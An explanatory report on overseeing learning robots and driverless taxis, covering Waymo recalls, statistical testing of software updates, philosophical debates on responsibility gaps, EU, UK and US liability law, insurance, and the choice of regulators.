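|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation systems in cars capable of driverless operation |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway operation |
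| School-bus query, 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles under investigation |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, 19 November 2026 | 4,488 in each | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

The figure for the November recalls comes from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and is consistent with Wilkins's "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That is the number in the June recall, so the report probably reused the old figure. The two November recalls appear to cover the same cars, the whole driverless fleet, so adding their totals would probably count each car twice.

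St-Pierre says the school-bus query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's vehicles. This is right if the fleet has 3,871 cars, but if it has 4,488, the share is about 65%.

### How to show that a repair worked

Engineers can start by running the old software on the recorded event to confirm that it drives past the bus again, then check that the new software waits. If the old version does not fail in the replay, the simulation has left out something that contributed to the failure, and the new version's success is little evidence that the repair works.

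They should then test whether the repair has caused problems elsewhere. Waymo's cars used to drive past school buses to get out of the way. If engineers make a car less likely to move, it may also block an ambulance. A test of the school-bus repair therefore has to include fire engines and ambulances, and a test of the freeway repair has to include the hazards the cars were avoiding when they drove between the cones.

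Staged tests come next. A school official supplied a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers so that Waymo could test two of its cars, according to a document published by the Oregon Legislature. Testing with several makes is sensible because their lights and stop arms may differ. Under the zero-event bound used for permits, if the cars make no mistakes in *n* encounters, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 passes in the parking lot without a mistake, that limit would be about one in 100.

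That is a useful result for a repair that does nothing, but it is far too weak for a fleet. To show with 95% confidence that cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation:

3/*n* = 1/10,000, so *n* = 30,000.

If each of the 2,895 cars under investigation met one stopped school bus a week, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in just over ten weeks of term. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. A good repair can also miss the target by chance. If the true rate is one violation per 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the maximum allowed, the fleet still has about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 encounters.

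An accurate count depends on a complete list of encounters. If Waymo counted only the buses its cars detected, it would leave out the buses they failed to recognise, which are the most dangerous cases. To check the list independently, an auditor could choose a sample of bus routes, find every Waymo car in the footage from the school districts' stop-arm cameras and compare these encounters with the company's list.

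The encounters also have to vary. Thirty thousand encounters at the same few stops, with the same buses, would reveal little about how the robot would behave on a narrow street in another city at dusk. And if the software treats a situation the same way every time, repeating that situation adds almost no information.

The number of encounters is harder to obtain for closed lanes because most cars on most nights pass no closure. The highway authority's records could supply it, provided crews log when they actually put out and remove the cones. Waymo could also drive past closures with a specialist at the wheel, which California still permits, and count how often the software would have entered the closed lane if the specialist had not intervened.

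A hospital will never collect 30,000 encounters with tape. It can stage 300 over a few days, with different tapes and floors, but these can only show that the failure rate is below one in 100. Whether that is good enough depends on the robot's speed and weight, and on whether a second safeguard, such as a bumper that stops the motors on contact, works when the first one fails.

### Why the version matters

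A company's safety record accumulates over many versions of its software, but passengers ride with only the latest one. Suppose Waymo's 4,488 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year and the company replaces the software every six weeks. One version would then cover

4,488 × 50,000 × 6/52 ≈ 26 million miles.

If nobody died in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 3 divided by 26 million, or about 11.6 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate of 1.09. To bring the limit down to the human rate, the fleet would have to run the same software for almost 15 months without a death.

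Injury crashes allow a better comparison with people. In 26 million miles, the fleet would have about 17 crashes with an injury at Waymo's published rate, compared with about 98 at the human benchmark rate. Six weeks would be enough to show that a version is much safer than human drivers on the roads the benchmark covers, but often not enough to show that it is worse than the previous version. If an update raised the injury crash rate by half, the fleet would have about 26 such crashes instead of 17, a difference that chance could easily produce.

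Companies can often reasonably argue that miles driven on older software still count, because most updates change only a small part of it. That argument failed in the school-bus case, where engineers changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour and a feature they had left alone began to cause violations. A list of changes in August 2025 would not have mentioned school buses.

A permit authority can handle this by counting miles driven by earlier versions in full when it estimates the overall injury rate, while requiring every new version to be tested again in the most dangerous situations. The authority should add to the list of situations after each incident, so that every later release has to pass the tests for school buses, closed lanes and officers directing traffic.

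### Four ways to approve a change

An overseer also has to decide which updates need permission. Regulators can review each version, agree on permitted changes in advance, let the company release updates gradually, or prohibit learning while the robot works.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval of each version | New tasks or places, or a return after repeated failures | Delays urgent repairs |
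| Changes agreed in advance | Routine retraining with known tests | Depends on foreseeing what a change may affect |
| Staged release with rollback | Catching frequent faults before the whole fleet has them | Misses rare faults, and the old version may be dangerous too |
| Ban on learning in use | Robots that nobody can retest continuously | Prevents useful adaptation and does not control ordinary updates |

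Fresh approval gives the regulator the most control, but it delays repairs. If an official had needed 60 days to review the school-bus repair, cars with a known fault would have kept driving near children for another 60 days. An emergency rule could let a company install a repair at once, as long as it restricts the service where possible and submits its evidence soon afterwards.

US medical-device law lets manufacturers have some changes reviewed in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they could cause. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A hospital contract could work the same way. For example, it could let the supplier retrain the robot on new pictures of tape,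 provided the new version stops in all 300 staged approaches and is no slower to make way for a trolley.

Such a plan works only if it tests more than the part that changes. A plan for Waymo's August 2025 update might have required the new predictions to be more accurate than the old ones, but predictions that passed that test could still have led cars past school buses. To catch this, the plan would have had to test how the whole car behaved around priority vehicles.

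In a staged release, a few robots get the new version first. If 50 taxis use it for a week at the same assumed mileage, they cover about 48,000 miles, so a week without a fault rules out only faults that occur more than once in about 16,000 miles. The school-bus fault was much rarer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn and received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. Even if police had cited only one violation in ten, the 50 taxis would probably have finished their week without any. A first stage of this size can therefore catch frequent faults, such as braking for every shadow, but is unlikely to catch an update that makes cars occasionally misjudge a school bus.

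Rollback (reinstalling the previous version) helps when an update has introduced the fault. Waymo could in principle have gone back to the software it used before August 2025, which did not show this behaviour, though it would have lost the update's other improvements. It had no such option for the closed-lane fault, because the June recall covered systems dating back to March 2022 and Waymo did not identify a release that had introduced the fault. When there is no safe version to return to, the operator has to restrict where the robot works.

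Banning robots from learning while in service would have little downside today, since most of them run software that does not change during use. A ban would stop a hospital robot from gradually learning to ignore barrier tape after hundreds of impatient nurses have waved it on, but it would also stop the robot from learning harmless things, such as which lift is slow in the morning. A hospital could instead let the robot update its map and travel times on its own, but require approval for any change to how it responds to people and barriers.

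The methods can be combined. Urgent repairs can go out in stages with immediate notice to the regulator, and routine retraining can follow a plan agreed in advance. Extending service to freeways, or resuming it there after two failed repairs, deserves a new review.

### Testing the upgrade itself

Most robot benchmarks test one version of a robot. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a benchmark that also tests the move from one version to the next. It covers seven properties:

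- whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use;
- whether it keeps to its rules when sensors or connections deteriorate;
- whether it recovers safely from failures;
- whether its rules still work in a new setting;
- whether it remains valid after an upgrade;
- how quickly a person can override it;
- whether its records are complete enough for an audit.

Testers start from a scenario template for one robot or a fleet, introduce a disturbance and measure how the system responds. For upgrades, the disturbance is a new version of one of the robot's abilities. Testers check whether the robot notices that its old assumptions no longer hold or keeps acting on them. The proposed measures include how often tasks still run safely after the upgrade, how often sequences of abilities still work, how often engineers have to roll the upgrade back, and how many conflicts it creates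 with the robot's rules.

Sequences of actions need their own test, because an update that works perfectly when tested alone can still make a later step fail. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine upstairs by calling a lift, entering it and pressing a button. The old lift software reported success when the doors had opened, but a new version reports success as soon as the lift has accepted the call. The robot now tries to enter before the doors open and drives into them. A fleet with mixed versions is even harder to test, because the same message may mean different things on different robots.

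Waymo's school-bus fault was a failure of this kind, in which a new prediction method interacted with an old rule about clearing the way. A benchmark that checked sequences after each upgrade might have caught it, but only if its scenarios had included a stopped school bus.

The benchmark is better suited to robots built from separate, replaceable abilities. Qin and colleagues designed it as part of a larger programme on such robots, and they acknowledge that their underlying design has not completed peer review. In these robots, an engineer can replace the lift software and test what depends on it. A single end-to-end controller has no separate lift software, and retraining it may change its behaviour anywhere, so the tester has to run the old and new versions through the same complete tasks and look for differences.

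An overseer can make that comparison without adopting the whole benchmark. Before each update, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 50 recorded or staged trips and ask the supplier to explain every trip on which the two versions behave differently. Most differences will be harmless, but if the old version stopped at tape and the new one did not, the hospital should refuse the update, even if the new version delivers more medicines on time.

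## Deciding who answers for harm

Suppose a hospital tests every update to its robot on 50 trips and rejects any that make the robot worse, but the robot still hurts someone. The injured person may want money, an explanation or somebody to blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame when a learning machine causes harm, while courts have the narrower job of deciding who pays.

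### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias first describes how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer hands over control along with a manual that sets out how the machine will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer stays responsible if the machine behaves differently. Learning upsets this arrangement because it changes the behaviour the manual describes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that runs into a small child while galloping. Neither the maker nor the parents told it to gallop. It had found out by experiment that galloping saves battery power.

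His argument has this form:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person controls it.
2. Nobody can control a machine without being able to predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. They therefore do not control it, and nobody is responsible for what it does.

Whether responsibility requires control depends on when a person must have that control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver cannot steer during the seizure but is responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. This case is a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires control at the moment of the accident. If control over the earlier decision is enough, a company that releases a robot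 meets the requirement because it controls the decision to release it.

Control also depends less on prediction than it seems to. Matthias rejects statistical prediction in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will work without error. He is right that nobody can tell from a failure rate which trip will end in a collision, but a hospital can reduce the risk without knowing that. It can hold the robot to walking pace and fit a bumper that cuts the motors on contact, and both measures work whatever the robot does next.

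The claim that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do is most convincing when the machine keeps learning at work, as the galloping dog does. The developer of a frozen controller can test the same version that will be used in the corridor, though not in every situation it will meet there. Even when people cannot predict a particular accident, they can often predict the kind of accident. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that anyone who uses a self-driving car knows it might hit a cyclist. It concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. That gap might include a hospital robot whose nightly rounds lead a confused patient to follow it out of the building, at least the first time this happens, but it does not include a robot that runs into a visitor, because people can foresee that kind of accident.

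The main reply to Matthias is that people can be answerable for knowingly releasing something unpredictable. He grants part of this in another footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers properly. But he adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. A supplier that tested its robot thoroughly, disclosed what it found and had good reasons to release it may have done nothing wrong. The reply therefore shows that somebody can be responsible for a learning machine, but not that somebody is to blame for every accident.

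Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can owe an answer even when they are not at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. We would think badly of a driver who shrugged this off, and the parents are entitled to hear what happened and what care the driver took. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

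Many of the people behind a robot, including its programmers and testers, meet both conditions, so Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. This does not settle the dispute about blame, because he deliberately defines answerability as something weaker. But it gives an injured person a claim that a supplier cannot dismiss by proving it was careful.

### When the machine chooses

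Robert Sparrow, in *Killer robots* (2007), asks who would be guilty of a war crime if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers cannot answer for choices the weapon makes based on its own experience, any more than parents can answer for children who have left home. Nor can the commanding officer, who did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon, he argues, would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

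Sparrow changes Matthias's argument by tracing the responsibility gap to the machine's own choices, which is a stronger condition than unpredictability. He also differs on what should follow, since Matthias believes society cannot do without learning machines, whereas Sparrow would keep the machines he describes out of war.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow, because they gave a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. The person who delegates a task remains responsible even if the one who receives it is nearly competent.

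Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to a delivery robot. He accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that its actions are sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who accepts the risk is responsible for shells that go astray. A robot that carries medicines does not choose its own ends, so by Sparrow's reasoning the managers who send it out accept the risk that it will sometimes go wrong and are responsible when it does.

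### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this debate runs several problems together. They distinguish four, which a robot could cause in the following ways:

- **Culpability.** An update makes a hospital robot mistake red tape for a floor marking. The engineers followed a sensible test plan and the nurses followed their training, so each has a legitimate excuse and nobody deserves the blame for an injury that was avoidable.
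- **Moral accountability.** A patient's daughter asks a nurse why the robot pushed past her mother's bed. The nurse cannot explain it, and neither can the engineer she telephones.
- **Public accountability.** A city lets a private company's software decide which pavements its delivery robots use. Residents ask the council why the robots crowd one crossing, and the officials, who have a duty to explain, do not know.
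- **Active responsibility.** The supplier's engineers think that protecting cleaners is the hospital's job, and the hospital thinks it is the supplier's. Nobody tests whether the robot detects a person who is kneeling, although no one has been hurt yet.

Learning software contributes to all four gaps, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think it created them. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little, known as the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Matthias and Sparrow for treating the responsibility gap as new and intractable, and for considering only culpability.

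They also doubt that one technical or legal fix will be enough. Software that explains its decisions may help investigators after an accident, but it does not show that anybody could have predicted the accident or had the authority to prevent it. Such explanations are not always necessary either, because a manager who knowingly puts an unexplainable vehicle on the road can be culpable for that decision. New liability rules may get the victim compensated without making anyone more careful, particularly if the company can easily afford the bill. They also do not address risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm.

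Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a framework for all four gaps, but leave most of the detail to later work. Their distinctions already help check a proposed remedy. Compulsory insurance, for example, would pay the patient's medical bills but would not help the nurse answer her daughter.

### The case that there is no problem

Simpson and Müller make the best case for accepting some harms for which nobody is to blame. They compare robots with bridges. An engineer builds a bridge to a required tolerance, which specifies the loads, temperatures and other conditions it must withstand. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building a stronger one would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

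For some products, a single failure does not show that something went wrong. Simpson and Müller imagine an anti-malarial drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations are consistent with the drug meeting that limit, and only figures for many patients can show that it exceeds the limit. A regulator could set a similar limit for robots. If the risk is as low as technologically feasible and fairly distributed, an injury within the limit is a misfortune that raises no special moral puzzle.

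*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that even if a responsibility gap exists, it might matter less than philosophers fear. Blame helps prevent similar harm and affirms the victim's worth, but engineers can sometimes prevent similar harm by repairing the machine, and a community can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. They object that Simpson and Müller assume we can set a reasonable standard of care for such machines, which is the point in dispute. When the standard is defined by what is technologically feasible, society is also tempted to leave the decision to engineers. Courts have become less willing to let medical experts alone decide what counts as negligent treatment, partly because professional opinion can reflect the profession's interests.

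The bridge comparison seems right for a robot with a known failure rate and a limit that the people at risk had some say in, but few robots meet that description. Bridge engineers can calculate loads and study past collapses, while a robot's failure rate may change with its next update. Repair without blame also depends on the repair working, and Waymo's first recall for closed freeway lanes did not fix the problem.

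### One injury and three kinds of claim

The law does not have to settle this dispute before it compensates anyone. Suppose a supplier updates a hospital's delivery robot on Monday night. The new version still stops at yellow tape, but it drives through red tape once in every 500 approaches. On Wednesday it does so and knocks over a visitor who is stepping out of a side room, and she breaks her wrist. (A cleaner hurt in the same way would often claim through workers' compensation instead.)

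| Claim | What the visitor must prove | Where unpredictability can block her |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the supplier or the hospital | The defendant owed her a duty of care and was careless, and this caused her injury | A careful defendant might also have missed the fault |
| Product liability, against the manufacturer | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | She may be unable to show what is wrong with a learned controller |
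| Strict liability, against the owner or operator | The robot caused her injury | It usually cannot, though some laws excuse extraordinary events |

A defendant can be liable in negligence without having foreseen the exact accident. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A collision with a hospital robot is foreseeable in the same sense, even if nobody can say why the software misread red tape.

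The visitor will find it harder to show that carelessness caused her injury. If the supplier tried red tape 50 times before releasing the update, it had about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Suppose the court decides that a careful supplier would have tried 300 times. Those tests would have had only a 45% chance of revealing the fault:

1 − (499/500)^300 ≈ 0.45.

She has to show that proper testing would more likely than not have prevented the accident, and on these figures it would not. She would need to persuade the court that reasonable care required testing at least 347 approaches. Courts rarely calculate this strictly, and she could look for other evidence of carelessness, such as an earlier near miss that the hospital ignored. But a claim based on inadequate testing becomes weaker as the fault becomes rarer.

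Product liability depends on whether the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and does not require proof of carelessness. The supplier may argue that one crossing in 500 is within the agreed limit, as with the drug. The visitor can answer that people are entitled to expect a robot to stop at a barrier every time.

Strict liability also avoids that argument. German law, for example, makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries the car causes, generally without proof of fault or defect. A similar rule for hospital robots would simplify the visitor's case, but it would make the hospital pay for injuries caused by software it could not inspect. The hospital should therefore insist on a contract that requires the supplier to reimburse it.

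### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A robot that a hospital bought in the summer of 2026 generally stays under the old rules, so the hospital may have some machines under the old rules and others under the new ones.

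Under the new rules, software counts as a product. If the robot's manufacturer bought the controller from another company, the visitor may be able to claim against both. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the supplier could not defend itself by proving that the robot was safe until Monday.

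Courts assessing a defect must also consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the robot. When a hospital retrains the robot without the supplier's consent and then puts it back into service, the law may treat the hospital as the manufacturer if the change is substantial, for example because it creates a new hazard.

The directive deals with the imbalance of information by requiring disclosure of evidence. The visitor first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the ward's incident report and a photograph of the tape. The court must then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the robot's log, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and order the supplier to present the material in a form she can understand.

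If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Driving through a barrier might well count as such a malfunction. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The supplier can rebut each of these presumptions.

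Manufacturers keep one defence that matters for learned behaviour. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while they controlled the product. The supplier would struggle to use this defence for the red tape. Although the fault was rare enough to weaken the negligence claim, anyone who ran a few thousand approaches would almost certainly find it.

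The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a supplier cannot hand over camera images that the robot's event recorder has already overwritten. A company that records less may be harder to sue, unless the court uses its power to presume a defect when proof is too difficult. Rules about what robots must record therefore affect compensation as well as investigation.

The directive also leaves claims based on fault to national law, including most claims against a hospital that merely uses the robot. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that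 the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not give an injured visitor a right to compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the further difficulty of dividing responsibility among the several companies that contribute to one system.

### Britain's insurers and an American verdict

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer first compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that its software was defective.

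Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle that the government authorises must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. A company can commit a crime by giving the authorities false or misleading safety information. The government has planned to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027. The Act does not cover a robot in a hospital corridor, so a visitor harmed by one in Britain would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

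In the United States, a jury can decide how to divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

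The case shows that a jury can blame a driver and a manufacturer for the same crash, even when the driver admits to being distracted. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver, so the case is a less useful guide to crashes involving driverless taxis, where there is no driver to share the blame. A jury's verdict also does not bind later courts, so future victims can learn little from it about what they will have to prove.

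### Insurance, funds and "electronic persons"

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons".

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar, because most countries already require it for cars. Suppose a hospital robot makes 40 trips a day, injures someone once in every 100,000 trips, and an average claim costs £50,000. It makes 14,600 trips a year, so the expected cost is

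14,600 ÷ 100,000 × £50,000 = £7,300 a year.

An insurer that charges hospitals more for robots that cause more injuries gives them a reason to choose safer ones. But the insurer has to know the injury rate, and an update can change that rate overnight. A fault shared by every robot of the same model could also bring claims from many hospitals in one week, which is much harder to insure than the same number of unrelated accidents.

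A compensation fund can cover people insurance misses, for example when nobody is liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt. The European Union's new directive lets member states use or create such funds for victims of defective products, preferably without public money. Critics usually object that a fund weakens suppliers' incentive to be careful. If every supplier pays the same levy, careful ones subsidise careless ones. Basing each supplier's levy on its injury record would reduce this problem, but the fund would need the same data that an insurer needs.

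Legal personhood would let a victim sue the robot itself, which would pay from its own assets or insurance. Supporters can point out that companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have feelings. But somebody has to give the robot its money. If the law requires the manufacturer to provide enough, the arrangement amounts to insurance. If it does not, the manufacturer could put a dangerous robot into service with almost no assets and leave the victim with a worthless claim. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that people could use such "synthetic persons" to shield themselves from liability.

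The comparison with companies also fails on blame, because a company has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. Punishing a robot would achieve nothing unless it could suffer, as Sparrow argued about autonomous weapons. The European Parliament itself concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Paying the victim and blaming a person

Compensation works better when it does not depend on blame. A visitor injured by a hospital robot needs money for her treatment within weeks, while an investigation may take a year or more. If she can get the money only by proving that somebody was careless, her lawyer has a strong reason to accuse whichever nurse was nearest. That nurse may be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine they had little control over.

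Before the robot arrives, a hospital can require the supplier to insure it and to compensate anyone it injures, whether or not the supplier was at fault. Investigators can assign blame later, and they should look for decisions that people controlled. An engineer who missed a fault that appears once in 500 approaches probably deserves no blame, but a manager who released the update after seeing the robot drive through tape, or who deleted the log afterwards, deserves a good deal of it.

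Payment alone gives the supplier too little reason to prevent harm. At £7,300 a year, injuries could become a minor business expense, and the supplier pays nothing when a robot drives through tape 20 times without touching anyone. The contract should also name a person at the supplier who will explain each injury to the victim, and require the supplier to investigate crossings that injure no one.

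## Choosing who oversees the robot and with what powers

A hospital can write duties into its contract with a robot's supplier, but it cannot make the supplier repair the same robot in other hospitals. It has no contract at all with a company whose delivery robot blocks its ambulance bay. Those problems need a public authority with legal powers, and it needs at least six:

- **Access to data**: reading logs, test results and near-miss reports without the company's consent.
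- **Entry and testing**: visiting the site and running its own trials, for example with red tape instead of yellow.
- **Permit conditions**: limiting where, when and how many robots may work.
- **Suspension**: stopping some or all of the service on preliminary evidence.
- **Control of updates**: requiring tests before new software reaches the fleet.
- **Penalties**: making it expensive to hide information or ignore an order.

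An agency's power to suspend a robot service can depend on its power to demand evidence, as a crash in San Francisco shows. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. The California DMV said that Cruise did not at first show its officials the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. An agency that could suspend the service but not demand the full video might have left the cars on the road.

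### Who could hold the powers

Most robots already fall partly under a sector regulator, such as a vehicle or workplace safety agency. These agencies know their field but often lack software engineers. When drivers reported that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own, NHTSA had to borrow engineers from NASA. The law professor Ryan Calo used that example in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) to argue for a small central agency that would bring robotics expertise into government and advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts. Calo did not propose that it take over other agencies' regulatory work, so it would hold few of the six powers.

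Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they are, set standards for testing them, and keep the riskiest off the market until their makers showed they were safe. Such an agency would have real power but could easily become a bottleneck. If 200 robot makers each submitted an update for approval every six weeks, it would receive more than 1,700 applications a year.

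Governments can also rely on private certifiers or leave decisions to cities. The table compares the options on expertise, speed, gaps between sectors and the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

| Overseer | Expertise | Speed | Risk of capture | Gaps between sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Strong on the setting, often weak on learned software | Fast if it can suspend a service | High where a few companies dominate | Large for robots that fit no sector |
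| Central robotics agency | Strong on software, weaker on wards and roads | Slow if it can only advise | Lower, because it deals with many industries | Small |
| Approval agency for algorithms | Strong on models, weak on the people and buildings around them | Slow for frequent updates | High, because companies know it best | Small for software, larger for hardware |
| Private certifier | Can hire specialists | Fast | High, because the manufacturer pays | Depends on what the law requires it to certify |
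| Local authority | Knows the streets and emergency services | Fast | Varies with how much the city wants the investment | Large, because rules change at the city boundary |

A certifier's conflict of interest can do serious harm. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, approved its quality procedures. Certifiers may also lack the skills to evaluate learning-based robots. Perlo and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect this of laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms.

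Sector regulators should probably keep binding powers and share a team of engineers, which is close to Calo's proposal. The team could help a hospital inspector read a robot's log or help a vehicle agency replay a crash. The law should also name a default regulator for any robot that no sector regulator covers, because the team's expertise is of little use if nobody has to act on it.

### A driverless taxi in San Francisco

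Three levels of government regulate driverless taxis in the United States. At the federal level, NHTSA sets standards for how cars are built and can order recalls, but it does not approve a car's software before use. If a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states cannot set a different standard for it.

States decide who may drive. In California, the DMV issues permits for driverless cars and decides where and under what conditions they may operate, as it did when it took Waymo off freeways. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

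San Francisco runs the streets, the police and the fire service but has no vote on either permit. In August 2023 its officials objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. The commission still voted three to one to approve round-the-clock paid service by Cruise and Waymo, less than two months before the Cruise crash. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017. Cities have more say on land they own. San Francisco's airport, for example, negotiated its own permit with Waymo.

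This division lets one agency act when another is slow. Its main fault is that the fire service, which is the first to see blocked fire engines, has the least power to do anything about them. A state could fix this without giving cities a veto, for example by requiring the DMV to answer a fire chief's complaint within a week and publish its reasons.

### A humanoid on its rounds

Suppose a humanoid robot loads parcels in an American warehouse, carries one along the pavement to a hospital and takes another into a flat. Its software stays the same, but the authority overseeing it changes from place to place.

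| Place | Who can act | What nobody clearly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | The workplace safety agency can inspect and fine the employer | Whether the robot's software is safe enough to sell to other employers |
| Pavement | The state or city, if it has a law on delivery robots | Legged robots, where the law describes small wheeled ones |
| Hospital | The workplace agency for staff; the Food and Drug Administration if the robot is a medical device | Approval of a robot that only carries parcels past patients |
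| Flat | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous consumer products | A delivery company's robot, which may not count as a consumer product |

The gap is widest for software updates. If the supplier changes the robot's software, its behaviour changes in all four places at once, but none of these agencies has a clear duty to check the new version first. NHTSA has proposed a programme called AV STEP, in which participating companies would disclose how they develop and oversee automated vehicles. Perlo and colleagues think other robots could use a similar programme, but note that it is unclear which agency would run it.

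### Europe's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 to most robots that are not vehicles, including warehouse and hospital robots. Motor vehicles have their own approval rules. The regulation also excludes many household appliances, so a home robot's coverage may depend on whether it counts as an appliance.

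Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories always need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of the six cover machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. When the component is built in, the outside assessment covers only that component.

Suppose a hospital robot has a learned controller that steers and a conventional laser scanner that cuts the motors when someone is close. The controller probably performs no safety function, so it doesn't need outside assessment, even though it determines whether the robot stops at tape. If the supplier replaces the scanner with a learned person detector, that detector may need outside assessment.

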